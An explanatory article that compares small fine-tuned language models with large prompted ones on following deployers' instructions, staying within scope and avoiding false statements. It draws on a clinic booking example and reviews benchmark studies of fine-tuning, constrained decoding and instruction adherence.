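# Do smaller specialised models follow deployment instructions more reliably than large general models?

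## What is being compared, and why narrow models are expected to obey

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies, hospitals and public offices now deploy these models for fixed jobs, such as sorting mail or taking bookings. These deployers want the model to follow their rules, stick to the job and say nothing false. Many expect a small model trained for one job to do this better than a frontier generalist, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Deployers normally direct a generalist with written instructions and do not retrain it.

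Suppose a clinic's appointment assistant is told to offer only free slots, ask for a date of birth before changing a booking, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. If it moves a patient's visit without asking for the date of birth, it fails on instruction adherence, which measures how often the output meets the stated instructions, whether or not it is otherwise a good answer. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before the visit and the assistant gives an opinion, it fails on scope compliance, which means accepting requests that belong to the job and declining those that do not, such as questions about medication. If it offers a place in a Saturday clinic that does not exist, researchers call that a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

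These failures can occur independently, and fixing one may have no effect on the others or make them worse. For example, an assistant that answered every message with the emergency number would never give drug advice or invent a clinic, but it would never book an appointment.

### What a deployer can change

Every such assistant begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, and a model's size is the number of them. A base model given the clinic's page of rules may well continue with more rules, because that is what tends to come next in ordinary text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on many kinds of request, each paired with a good response. This improves performance on a broad range of tasks. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), a benchmark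 of language tasks in Maltese, instruction-tuned models averaged higher than base models on every task when the prompt contained no examples.

An instruction-tuned model can take the clinic's rules as a system prompt, which is text the deployer places before anything a patient writes. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can also serve a bank, and when the clinic changes a rule, someone only has to edit the prompt.

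Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The clinic, or a contractor, collects examples of the assistant behaving as it should and trains the model further on them, so the behaviour no longer depends on a written reminder. The drawback is that nobody can open the weights and read or correct the rule. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights (16 million), LoRA might train two strips of 4,000 by 16 (128,000 numbers in total) and add their product to the table. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, used LoRA to teach models to mark who does what to whom in a sentence. For a model of 7.6 billion weights, they trained 20.2 million, about a quarter of one per cent.

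Constrained decoding enforces a set format from outside the model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software removes the fragments that would break the format. This guarantees that other programs can read the result. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) recommends constrained decoding at every step of an automated system. The clinic could use it to ensure that the assistant names only slots on the list.

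Constrained decoding, which forces output into a set format, cannot ensure that a booking assistant picks the right slot, or that it should be booking at all. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a home-automation system and included requests for devices that the building did not have. The models answered these requests with 70 commands, 53 of which named a different device that did exist there. A filter on valid device names would have let all 53 through. Strict formats can also lower answer quality. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a study of small models working as agents, describes constrained decoding as a way to target the format errors that dominate small models' runs, but cites earlier studies that found a trade-off with quality.

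### The case for narrowness

The belief in small specialised models is widespread. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose ones. One reason it gave was that general models lose accuracy on tasks that need the context of a particular business. The prediction came in a press release without measurements, so it is evidence only of what the industry expected.

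The fullest argument for this belief is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues. They write about agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling other software. They count a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under ten billion parameters.

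One of their arguments (A4 in their numbering) is that an agent uses only a small part of a model's range. Developers take a generalist that can write sonnets and debug code, then write pages of prompt to confine it to that part. If the job needs nothing else, a small model fine-tuned for the same prompts should suffice. Another argument (A5) concerns format. An agent passes the model's output to ordinary code, which breaks if the layout is wrong. The clinic's booking software, for example, might require a date, a time and a patient number in a fixed order. A generalist has learned many layouts and will occasionally produce the wrong one. A model trained to produce only one layout should make that mistake less often.

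Belcak and colleagues build a practical procedure around these two arguments. An agent that repeats the same calls leaves a log of requests and responses that can become training data, and they suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. The deployer groups the logged calls into tasks, picks a small model for each and fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, so the deployer can fix a fault overnight. Belcak and colleagues estimate that specialised small models could reliably take over about 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for and did not run the replacements.

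Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) have since offered an explanation for why narrowness should help. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model to call software tools and found that it far outscored older versions of ChatGPT and Claude that had only a prompt. They attribute this to "parameter dilution": most of a large model's weights serve purposes other than the task, and the model tends towards long explanations or inventive solutions when the task needs one exact command. Their experiment did not test that explanation. They also concede that their training data and test were closely coupled, which leaves open how the model would do with unfamiliar tools.

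The paper by Belcak and colleagues is a position paper that argues from other people's measurements and contains no experiment on obedience. Its authors work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that models of every size run on, and two of the small-model families they cite as evidence, Nemotron-H and Hymba, are NVIDIA's own. None of this makes the argument wrong, but its reach is limited. A4 concludes only that a small model is good enough, not that it is better. A5 does claim an advantage, but only for format, which doesn't cover an instruction such as "ask for the date of birth first". Neither premise mentions size, and a large model trained the same way on one layout would share the advantage. Size matters because of cost, since a small model is the one that a clinic can afford to retrain.

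Later writing has not always kept these things apart. Sharma and Mehta include a table where an 8-billion-parameter model gives valid output 98.7 per cent of the time, against 92.1 per cent for a large one. They label the values "representative (fill with your measurements)", so these are not experimental results. Even as an illustration, the comparison is unfair to the large model, because only the small model uses constrained decoding. Without it, the small model's figure drops to 94.3 per cent.

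### The case for size

Belcak and colleagues themselves record the main objection, which is that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation on any single task that uses ordinary language. Scaling laws, which describe the measured improvement in language models as they grow, support this by showing large models ahead across many specialised tasks. Another argument is the hypothesis that large models contain a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation in which they combine meaning from different languages and subjects, and that small models lack the room for one. The objection has force even for a narrow job like booking at the clinic, because patients word their requests in many ways. Someone will ask to come "the day after Mum's op, but not if it's the same doctor", and the assistant has to understand that before it can apply any booking rule.

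One reply is that studies of scaling usually keep the network's design the same, whereas small models may work better with designs of their own. Another is that small models are cheap enough to run for longer on each answer. A third is that agents break large problems into pieces so simple that deep understanding adds little, and a fourth is that a deployer can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough for the task.

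Measurements show that some of the pieces are simpler than others. Kasnesis and colleagues set out to apply the procedure of Belcak and colleagues to a running system, and compared untuned models on the system's five kinds of call. On four of them, they found no statistically clear difference between their best all-round local model, which has 26 billion parameters, and two commercial models. On the fifth, writing code for the system's own interface, the local model succeeded in 80 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in all of them.

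The fine-tuning argument does not answer the objection about size. The objection compares small and large models that have had the same training, whereas the argument compares a small model fine-tuned for the task with a large one that has not been. A clinic may face that choice if it cannot afford to fine-tune a large model or the vendor does not allow it.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, argue that in a routine business process a small model should turn the incoming message into structured fields, and databases and ordinary code should do the rest. They reject running the process on either a frontier model or a small model trained to imitate one. In their central proof, X is the patient's message, Y is the correct answer and Z is some fact held elsewhere, such as which slots are free this morning. If Y depends on Z even once X is known, any system that receives only X must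 sometimes be wrong. A system that looks Z up and applies the correct rule errs no more often than its small model misreads the message. The proof is sound, but it compares a model without the database to a system with one. It gives no reason to prefer a small model to a large one when both can look up the same records. It also applies to a fine-tuned model as much as to any other, because training cannot supply this morning's free slots.

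### Size and training in one comparison

A small specialised model differs from a large general one in both size and specialisation. The table lists the possible combinations.

| | General: directed by a prompt only | Specialised: trained further for the job |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A 3-billion-parameter model with the clinic's rules in its system prompt | The same model after fine-tuning on the clinic's bookings |
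| **Large** | A frontier model with the same system prompt | A large model after the same fine-tuning |

Moving down a column changes the size and nothing else. Moving along a row changes only the training. The popular comparison runs diagonally, from the top right to the bottom left, and its result is a difference between two effects:

tuned small − prompted large = (tuned small − prompted small) − (prompted large − prompted small)

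If the tuned small model beats the untuned large one, training helped the small model more than extra size would have. The result doesn't show how a large model with the same training would perform.

Most published comparisons are diagonal in this way, and have been since at least 2023, when *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared specialised clinical models of 345 million parameters with general models that were only prompted. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) refers to both sides of the comparison in its title. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that compact models with task-specific training outperform large ones without it. In *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025), a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters scored 0.88 at spotting anomalies in business processes, while an instruction-tuned model of 70 billion scored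 0.562. The researchers found this unsurprising, since only the smaller model had been trained on the task. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (2026) criticises the lack of consistent task-by-task comparisons between small and large models.

The effort put into each model is also often unequal. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, found that every fine-tuned classifier beat every prompted model by at least seven percentage points. It adds that putting worked examples or retrieved documents in the prompt would probably have raised the prompted models' scores. Results also depend on which general model is chosen for comparison. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a trained model with 4 billion parameters beat Claude Opus 4.8 on algorithmic problems and algebra, but lost to GPT-5.5 on both.

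In *Small or Large?*, Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025) tested three of the four combinations of model size and tuning on a task from a cancer registry in British Columbia, sorting pathology reports into nineteen tumour groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the small general-purpose model RoBERTa scored 0.01 before tuning and 0.78 after it, and an untuned model of 12 billion parameters scored 0.54. Tuning the small model therefore added 0.77, while switching to the bigger model added 0.53, which put the tuned small model 0.24 ahead. The researchers left out the fourth combination, a tuned bigger model, to mirror the limited resources of real hospitals.

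Size alone does not explain even the 0.53, because RoBERTa is an older type of network that cannot follow varied written instructions. Its untuned score is therefore a poor guide to how a small modern assistant would perform with a prompt. The tuned small models can also lose their lead when training data is scarce. On a harder task with only 1,000 training reports, two of the three off-the-shelf small models scored 0.60 and 0.61 after tuning, below the untuned 12-billion-parameter model's 0.65.

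Three other designs give clearer answers. One is to test the same model before and after tuning, which isolates the effect of training. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) did this at IBM in *A Small Model Asks Better*. The task, which would be familiar to the clinic, was to decide whether a user's question was ambiguous and, if so, ask what the user meant. They ran the same 3-billion-parameter models with a prompt and with LoRA to rule out a difference in capacity as the explanation for the result.

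Testing one family of models at several sizes comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Larger models do not always do better. In the home-automation study, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model planned better than the 2-billion-parameter one but was worse at issuing device commands. The effect of size can also depend on whether the models have been trained for the task. *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation* (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 on legal work. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between them in drafting a court's reasoning but widened it in predicting the charge.

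For a deployer who can train either, the useful comparison is between a tuned small model and a tuned large one. In that comparison, the larger model's advantage often shrinks but doesn't disappear. Li and colleagues measured a clear gain from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and almost none from 7 to 14 billion. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) found only marginal gains at 14 billion over 7 or 8 billion once all the models had trained on the task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages and trained every model to its best performance, found no tangible benefit from size.

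*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares small and large models, with and without specialised training, as assistants that question patients before they see a doctor. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters before and after LoRA training on about 3,000 dialogues, and compared them with GPT-4.1. Before training, all three fell short of GPT-4.1. After training, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models matched or passed it, while the largest model's score fell slightly on one measure of diagnosis. The researchers suspect that 3,000 dialogues were too few to train the largest model properly. If so, a large specialised model could do better than these results suggest.

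They also tested MedGemma-4B, a small model specialised in medicine but not trained to interview patients. It gathered less of the relevant information than human clinicians did, and the researchers suggest that its general medical training may have weakened its ability to follow instructions for an unfamiliar task.

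## Training one fixed task into a small model

General medical training did not teach MedGemma-4B to interview patients. Fine-tuning for a fixed task is more direct, because every training example shows that task done correctly. For the clinic, an example might pair the message "Can I come on Tuesday at three? I'm patient 4471" with an output that gives the date, time and patient number in the order the booking software needs.

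### From a written rule to changed weights

Before training, a general assistant would probably start its reply with "Sure!". Suppose it gives the correct first fragment, the year, a probability of only 0.05. Training raises that probability, then does the same for the next fragment, and so on through thousands of examples. It does this by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For an input x and a correct output made up of fragments y₁ to y_T, the loss is

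loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next fragment, given the input and the fragments before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss and a probability of 0.98 adds only 0.02. The sum covers the output alone, so the model gets no practice at writing patients' messages. After each small batch of examples, the training software works out which way to move each trainable weight to lower the average loss, and moves it slightly. Since the probabilities of all possible fragments add up to one, raising the year's probability lowers that of "Sure!". Eventually the model writes the date first even if no prompt mentions a format.

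*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, by Despina Christou and Grigorios Tsoumakas, tests whether fine-tuned small models need a list of permitted labels in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the models to label the relation between two people or things in a sentence. The models produced a valid label about as often without the list (87.5 per cent of the time) as with it (88.2 per cent), and scored 3.2 points higher without it.

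A model that has only a prompt must process the rule again at every request, along with everything else in the context, and the rule's wording may not settle hard cases. He and colleagues gave seven untuned models the same written rules for deciding whether a user's question was ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 93.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification on more than half of the questions that only looked ambiguous. GPT-4o got 92.4 per cent of these lookalikes right but missed more than half of the ambiguous questions. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model did well on both, getting 91.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 96.2 per cent of the lookalikes right. Its training data included 742 lookalikes, and accuracy on borderline cases fell sharply when the researchers left them out. Training therefore teaches a rule's limits only if the examples show them,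 so the clinic would need examples where the assistant should ask for a date of birth and others where it should not.

A rule trained into the weights can also depend on the conditions under which the model learned it. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to sort documents by the kind of sensitive information in them. The model worked only when requests had the same plain layout as the training examples. Through the usual chat interface, it continued the document instead of classifying it, and accuracy dropped to almost zero.

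In tasks like this, much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from teaching the model the deployer's own conventions. Dobrovolskyi's model put 86.3 per cent of documents in the correct one of seven broad categories before training and 95.0 per cent after. The gain was much larger for the 51 subcategories, from 19.0 to 48.2 per cent, because the untuned model often wrote labels that were not in the scheme. GPT-5 made the same mistake and got only 11.6 per cent right. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning taught it to keep to the format and raised its score at routing bank customers' queries from 22.2 to 60.5 per cent. Its scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, and it improved little on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

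Training a model on one set of conventions can also make it less accurate on documents from a new source. On medical transcripts from a source that Dobrovolskyi had kept out of the training data, the untuned model classified every document correctly, while the tuned model classified only 82 per cent correctly. The tuned model labelled the other 18 per cent as personal information, and its explanations cited the American health privacy law.

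### What an enforced format guarantees

An agent makes many model calls, so small differences in reliability add up. Suppose a workflow makes 20 calls, format errors occur independently, and any one error makes the workflow fail. If each call keeps the format 99 per cent of the time, the workflow succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. Software can detect a format error and ask the model to try again, but this helps only if the model doesn't repeat the error. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that small models tended to repeat the same format errors across repeated samples and different randomness settings.

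Constrained decoding can prevent these errors without any training. The software first turns the format into rules that determine which fragments may come next at any point. It then sets the probability of every other fragment to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all permitted fragments u

If the format requires a digit and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Sure", 0.06 to "2" and 0.02 to "1", the constraint excludes "Sure". If no other digit has any probability, rescaling gives "2" a probability of 0.75 and "1" a probability of 0.25. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities, so it works on a frontier model as well as a small one, as long as the vendor supports it. This weakens the argument that agents need specialised models because general ones occasionally produce the wrong layout, since neither model can break a constraint that both run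 under.

Chavan tested the method on five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, the share of outputs with a valid structure ranged from 78.6 to 100 per cent across the models, and with constraints it was 100 per cent for all five. The constraints also improved some of the content. Two models had been writing prices as text when the format called for numbers, and they got the prices right once the software prevented this.

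Other errors remained in a task that required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, which was valid because the format required at least one call. A 1-billion-parameter model made both calls but filled the email body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which would have passed a check on structure.

Enforcing an output format can also make correct answers wrong. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only described the format, 91.5 per cent of the entries were correct. When the software enforced it, 48.0 per cent were, although every entry was valid in both cases. Nearly all the new errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a booking for 180.

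These results conflict less than they seem to. Chavan's models gained most where they had been breaking the format, while Ray's calendar model had no format errors to remove, so it could only get worse. Ray also found that constraints raised the accuracy of one small model, SmolLM2, because it kept the format so poorly without them. Ray advises letting the model work out its answer freely and enforcing the format afterwards. This kept accuracy at 91.5 per cent in the calendar test, but only because ordinary code repackaged answers the model had already given.

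The chance of getting all 20 calls right is much lower once content counts as well as format. If every call were as hard as Ray's calendar task, the better version would get all 20 right only about 17 per cent of the time (0.915²⁰), even with perfect formatting. The case for specialised models therefore depends on whether they get the content right more often.

### Specialists against prompted models

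*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reports one of the largest leads for a very small model over recent frontier models. Each test item gives a sentence with two marked names, and the model must pick the relation between them from a fixed list. For a sentence about someone graduating from a school, the answer might be "educatedAt". The researchers trained five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 examples per run and tested them on seven general benchmarks. They scored the models by micro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of real relations it finds.

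The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, its prompt included two worked examples, while the prompts for the other two models had none. A version of the same small model trained and run without examples scored 0.71, so most of its lead over GPT-5.4 disappears when neither model has examples. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.82 without examples and beat both frontier models on all seven benchmarks.

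The conditions favoured the trained models in other ways. These models had learned each benchmark's labels from its own training data, while the frontier models saw only a list of the labels. Scoring required an exact match, so a sensible synonym counted as an error. One tuned model lost a point for answering "inception" where the benchmark's label was "org:founded". GPT-5.4 ran on its default setting, without extended reasoning, and nothing enforced the answer format. On two further benchmarks, based on biographies and fiction, 13 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers and 10 per cent of Claude's did not use a valid label. The researchers acknowledge that enforcing the format would remove this part of the gap.

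It is hard to say how much examples in the prompt would have helped the frontier models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five other models with up to eight examples, and the effect varied widely. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with eight examples, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. A gain of 0.06 would not close a gap of 0.13, but neither model was a frontier model in 2026.

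The result also depends little on the small models being modern language models. The older RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, also averaged 0.83 after training on the same benchmarks. Fine-tuning did not always work, however. Of the 30 tuned versions, one wrote out reasoning instead of a label and scored zero, and another mixed up the benchmarks' labels and scored 0.28. Both were 3-billion-parameter models running without examples. A deployer would have to test the particular model it had trained, since a good average for the method is weak evidence of how well one training run worked.

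The ToolBench result is weaker evidence, although the margin is larger. Jhandi and colleagues trained OPT-350M, which Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples of requests that call for outside software. It passed 77.55 per cent of 1,100 test requests. ChatGPT passed 26.00 per cent and Claude 2.73 per cent, but these were early versions, so the figures don't show how current frontier models would perform.

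Another baseline, ToolLLaMA, casts doubt on the claim that specialised training explains the result. ToolBench's creators had fine-tuned this 7-billion-parameter model on their own data, yet its best pass rate was only 30.18 per cent. If training on the task were the whole explanation, ToolLLaMA should have come much closer to the smaller model. The scoring may partly explain the gap. ChatGPT judged the written steps of each solution, and the evaluation did not require live calls to the software. A model that had learned to write in the expected style could therefore have passed with calls that would have failed in use.

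Later work on tool calling shows smaller effects that are easier to interpret. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that six models improved at both choosing and calling tools after fine-tuning. The tuned Qwen models also did better on outside benchmarks, where the precision of their tool choices rose by up to 25.8 per cent. This is some evidence that such training does more than prepare a model for one test.

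Tone of voice is closer to what deployers usually put in a system prompt. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) studies how to make models answer questions in a style suitable for speech. The paper counts an answer as conversational if it scores at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which gives higher scores to text with short words and sentences. When the prompt stated this target, Llama 3.2 1B met it in 23.1 per cent of answers. After training on 9,000 examples, the model met it in 97.4 per cent, with a shorter prompt that did not mention the scale.

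In Marquardt and Brule's tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 examples scored between 23 and 95 per cent, depending on the training settings. Only three of the 18 combinations of settings passed 90 per cent, compared with 11 when the model was trained on 1,000 examples. Marquardt and Brule stress that 100 examples were enough. A clinic could get a good result from that many, but it would need to try several settings and keep other examples aside for testing.

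The study used a reading-ease score, which doesn't measure whether an answer sounds natural, and the researchers had used the same score to select their training examples. The prompted models were given a description of the style but no sample answers. Restack, which sponsored the work, sells software for running custom models, so it had an interest in the result.

### When the larger model gets the same training

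Marquardt and Brule also fine-tuned two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on the same data. He et al. did the same with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Both studies therefore cover smaller and larger models, each with and without fine-tuning.

| Percentage correct or on target | Small, prompted | Small, tuned | Larger, prompted | Larger, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
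| Spotting ambiguous questions: Granite 3B and GPT-OSS-20B (He and colleagues) | 64.8 | 96.6 | 74.4 | 90.1 |
| Conversational tone: Llama 1B and GPT-4.1 mini (Marquardt and Brule) | 23.1 | 97.4 | 45.6 | 97.6 |

In both rows, the larger model does better with only a prompt, and training helps the small model more. For tone, training closes the gap. On ambiguous questions, the small model leads after training, but its lead is harder to attribute to size because the two models come from different developers. Neither study fine-tuned a frontier model. In the first study, the best prompted model was GPT-4o at 79.4 per cent, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.1, so choosing a newer model would not have replaced training on this task.

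Training also makes a large difference at every small size. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a study from the payments company Mastercard, covers models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters that extract merchants' details from card transactions. Across 16 pairings of model and prompt, the tuned version scored between 20.8 and 92.1 points higher than the untuned one. The 8-billion-parameter model that Mastercard uses in production reaches an F1 of 96.95 per cent.

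After training, the benefit of a larger model depends on the task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did not improve results on the general benchmarks. In the tool-calling study, tuned Qwen models with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as those with 7 billion, but a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 1.3 billion on every measure.

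*NIFT-SQL* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a larger model performs better. It trained models of 421 million and 4 billion parameters on exactly the same data to find the database tables needed to answer a question. As part of a combined search system, the larger model put every necessary table in the first eight results 10 to 19 percentage points more often, but took 10 to 17 times as long per table. These figures come from a single validation set.

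More training data does not necessarily let the smaller model catch up. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as the number of training examples rises from 5,000 to 15,000. At all three sizes, the loss fell by about 20 per cent on leasing data and about 8 per cent on security data. Since the larger models started with a lower loss, they stayed ahead.

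Size may matter most for inputs unlike those in training. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) examines models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the advantage of larger models on the kind of data used in training, leaving differences of 0.014 and 0.026 on the study's measure. On experiments absent from the training data, the differences were 0.104 and 0.172, and larger models kept most of the advantage they had before fine-tuning. If the same holds for bookings, a small tuned model could match a large one on the clinic's usual messages but fall behind when a patient asks for something the training data didn't cover.

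## Following written instructions the model was not trained on

A fine-tuned model learns the clinic's rules as they stood when the training examples were collected. If the clinic later stops offering telephone appointments, it will want the assistant to stop offering them too, preferably the same day. Retraining means writing new examples and testing the result, so most deployers would first try adding a line to the system prompt. That works only if the model follows a written instruction it was not trained on, even one that contradicts its training.

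### How researchers measure adherence

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check. A prompt might set a minimum number of words, forbid commas or require a particular closing phrase. Using only such instructions avoids slow checking by hand and disagreement over whether a reply follows an instruction such as "write with a funny tone".

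Many prompts contain several instructions, so replies can be scored by instruction or by prompt. If a reply follows two of a prompt's three instructions, the instruction-level score is two thirds and the prompt-level score is zero. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of the instructions but every instruction in only 76.9 per cent of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues also report a loose version of each score, which ignores an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". The clinic's booking software could not read a reply that began that way, so the strict prompt-level score is the most relevant one for the clinic.

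IFEval tests only the form of a reply, so a message can pass by having the right length and no commas and still give a patient the wrong date. IFBench, a newer and harder test, raises the number of constraint types to 58, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), but it also uses only constraints that code can verify.

Small models can reliably follow a simple formatting rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), researchers asked Phi-3.5-mini to judge online comments. It complied almost every time when a system prompt told it to answer only "True" or "False". Nearly all its replies were in the wrong format when it had neither that prompt nor worked examples.

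### Instructions that contradict habit

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested instructions that conflict with what a model has learned, unlike an instruction to answer "True" or "False". They told five general-purpose Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem. Each task had three datasets and three wordings of the instruction. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

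A model that chooses a wrong option may be obeying, or it may not know the right one. To separate the two, the researchers also ran every question with the ordinary instruction. Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) covers only the questions that the model got right in that ordinary run:

IFFR = (questions answered correctly in both runs) / (questions answered correctly in the ordinary run)

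"Correctly" here always refers to the original answer, so a correct answer in the second run means that the model ignored the changed instruction.

Suppose the clinic's assistant labels urgent messages 1 and routine ones 2, and new software requires the opposite. In a test on 100 messages, the assistant labels 80 correctly under the old scheme. After the clinic adds the new rule to the prompt, the assistant still gives the old label to 60 of those 80, so its IFFR is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Dividing by all 100 messages would give 60 per cent, which understates how often the assistant fails to follow the new rule, because the total includes 20 messages it had mislabelled under the old scheme.

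The table gives results for one dataset from each task. RACE-Middle contains reading questions for school pupils, Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews, and MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters (billions) | RACE-Middle: accuracy with the ordinary instruction (%) | RACE-Middle: IFFR (%) | Rotten Tomatoes: IFFR (%) | MultiArith: IFFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.15 | 95.72 | 93.57 | 60.69 |
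| 2 | 81.11 | 97.97 | 84.14 | 21.51 |
| 4 | 90.62 | 80.74 | 36.83 | 19.91 |
| 9 | 92.76 | 25.09 | 49.92 | 5.19 |
| 27 | 95.01 | 4.15 | 8.63 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still gave the correct answer to 95.72 per cent of those questions. For the largest model, the equivalent figure was 4.15 per cent. The models in between did less well than the trend might suggest. The 9-billion-parameter model avoided the correct answer no better than a program choosing at random among four options, which would pick it 25 per cent of the time.

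The trend also has exceptions. On Rotten Tomatoes and on a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model failed to follow the instruction more often than the 4-billion-parameter one. The failure rate depended heavily on the wording. For the 9-billion-parameter model on the financial sentences, it averaged 57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A deployer using a model of this size could therefore get very different results by rephrasing the same rule.

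On MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5.19 per cent at 9 billion parameters to 17.73 per cent at 27 billion. Of the dataset's 180 problems, the 9-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer to about 7 that it could solve, and the 27-billion-parameter model to about 31. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable, since the 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 problems in the ordinary run. A low rate on the maths tasks also does not prove that a model followed the instruction, because the IFFR counts only a return to the original answer as a failure and ignores any other wrong number.

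Testing one family of models makes it easier to compare sizes, but other families may behave differently. The instructions are also artificial, since a clinic would not ask for wrong answers. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only general-purpose models, so their results cannot show whether specialised training makes a small model more or less likely to change its behaviour when instructed.

Results from other model families show that large models do not always follow unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions with instructions that conflict with habits models commonly learn in training, such as writing code without comments or answering incorrectly on purpose. On the English questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers, DeepSeek-V3.1, which is far larger than any of the Qwen3.5 models above, scored zero. GPT-4.1 scored 30.82 per cent and o3-mini scored 93.91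 per cent.

One study does include specialised models. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested seven decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Developers train them to make decisions, but the user still supplies the question and the rules in writing. Delaunay gave them 300 routine medical notes with an added rule, such as classifying a case as immediate, whatever the symptoms, if the note contained the code word "saffron".

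A 421-million-parameter model never followed the rule when it chose from a list of categories, and followed it in 7 per cent of cases when it answered a yes-or-no question. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the figures were 23 and 55 per cent. All five decision models with 3 billion parameters or more followed the rule in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. The 421-million-parameter model nevertheless had the highest accuracy of all the models on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

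Delaunay also compared a 4-billion-parameter decision model with a general Qwen3.5 model built on the same network. When choosing from a list, the specialised model followed the rule in 87.7 per cent of cases and the general model in 84.0 per cent. When answering yes or no, the figures were 96.0 and 94.7 per cent. In this test, specialised training made little difference to how well the model followed a new rule, but having too few parameters made a large difference.

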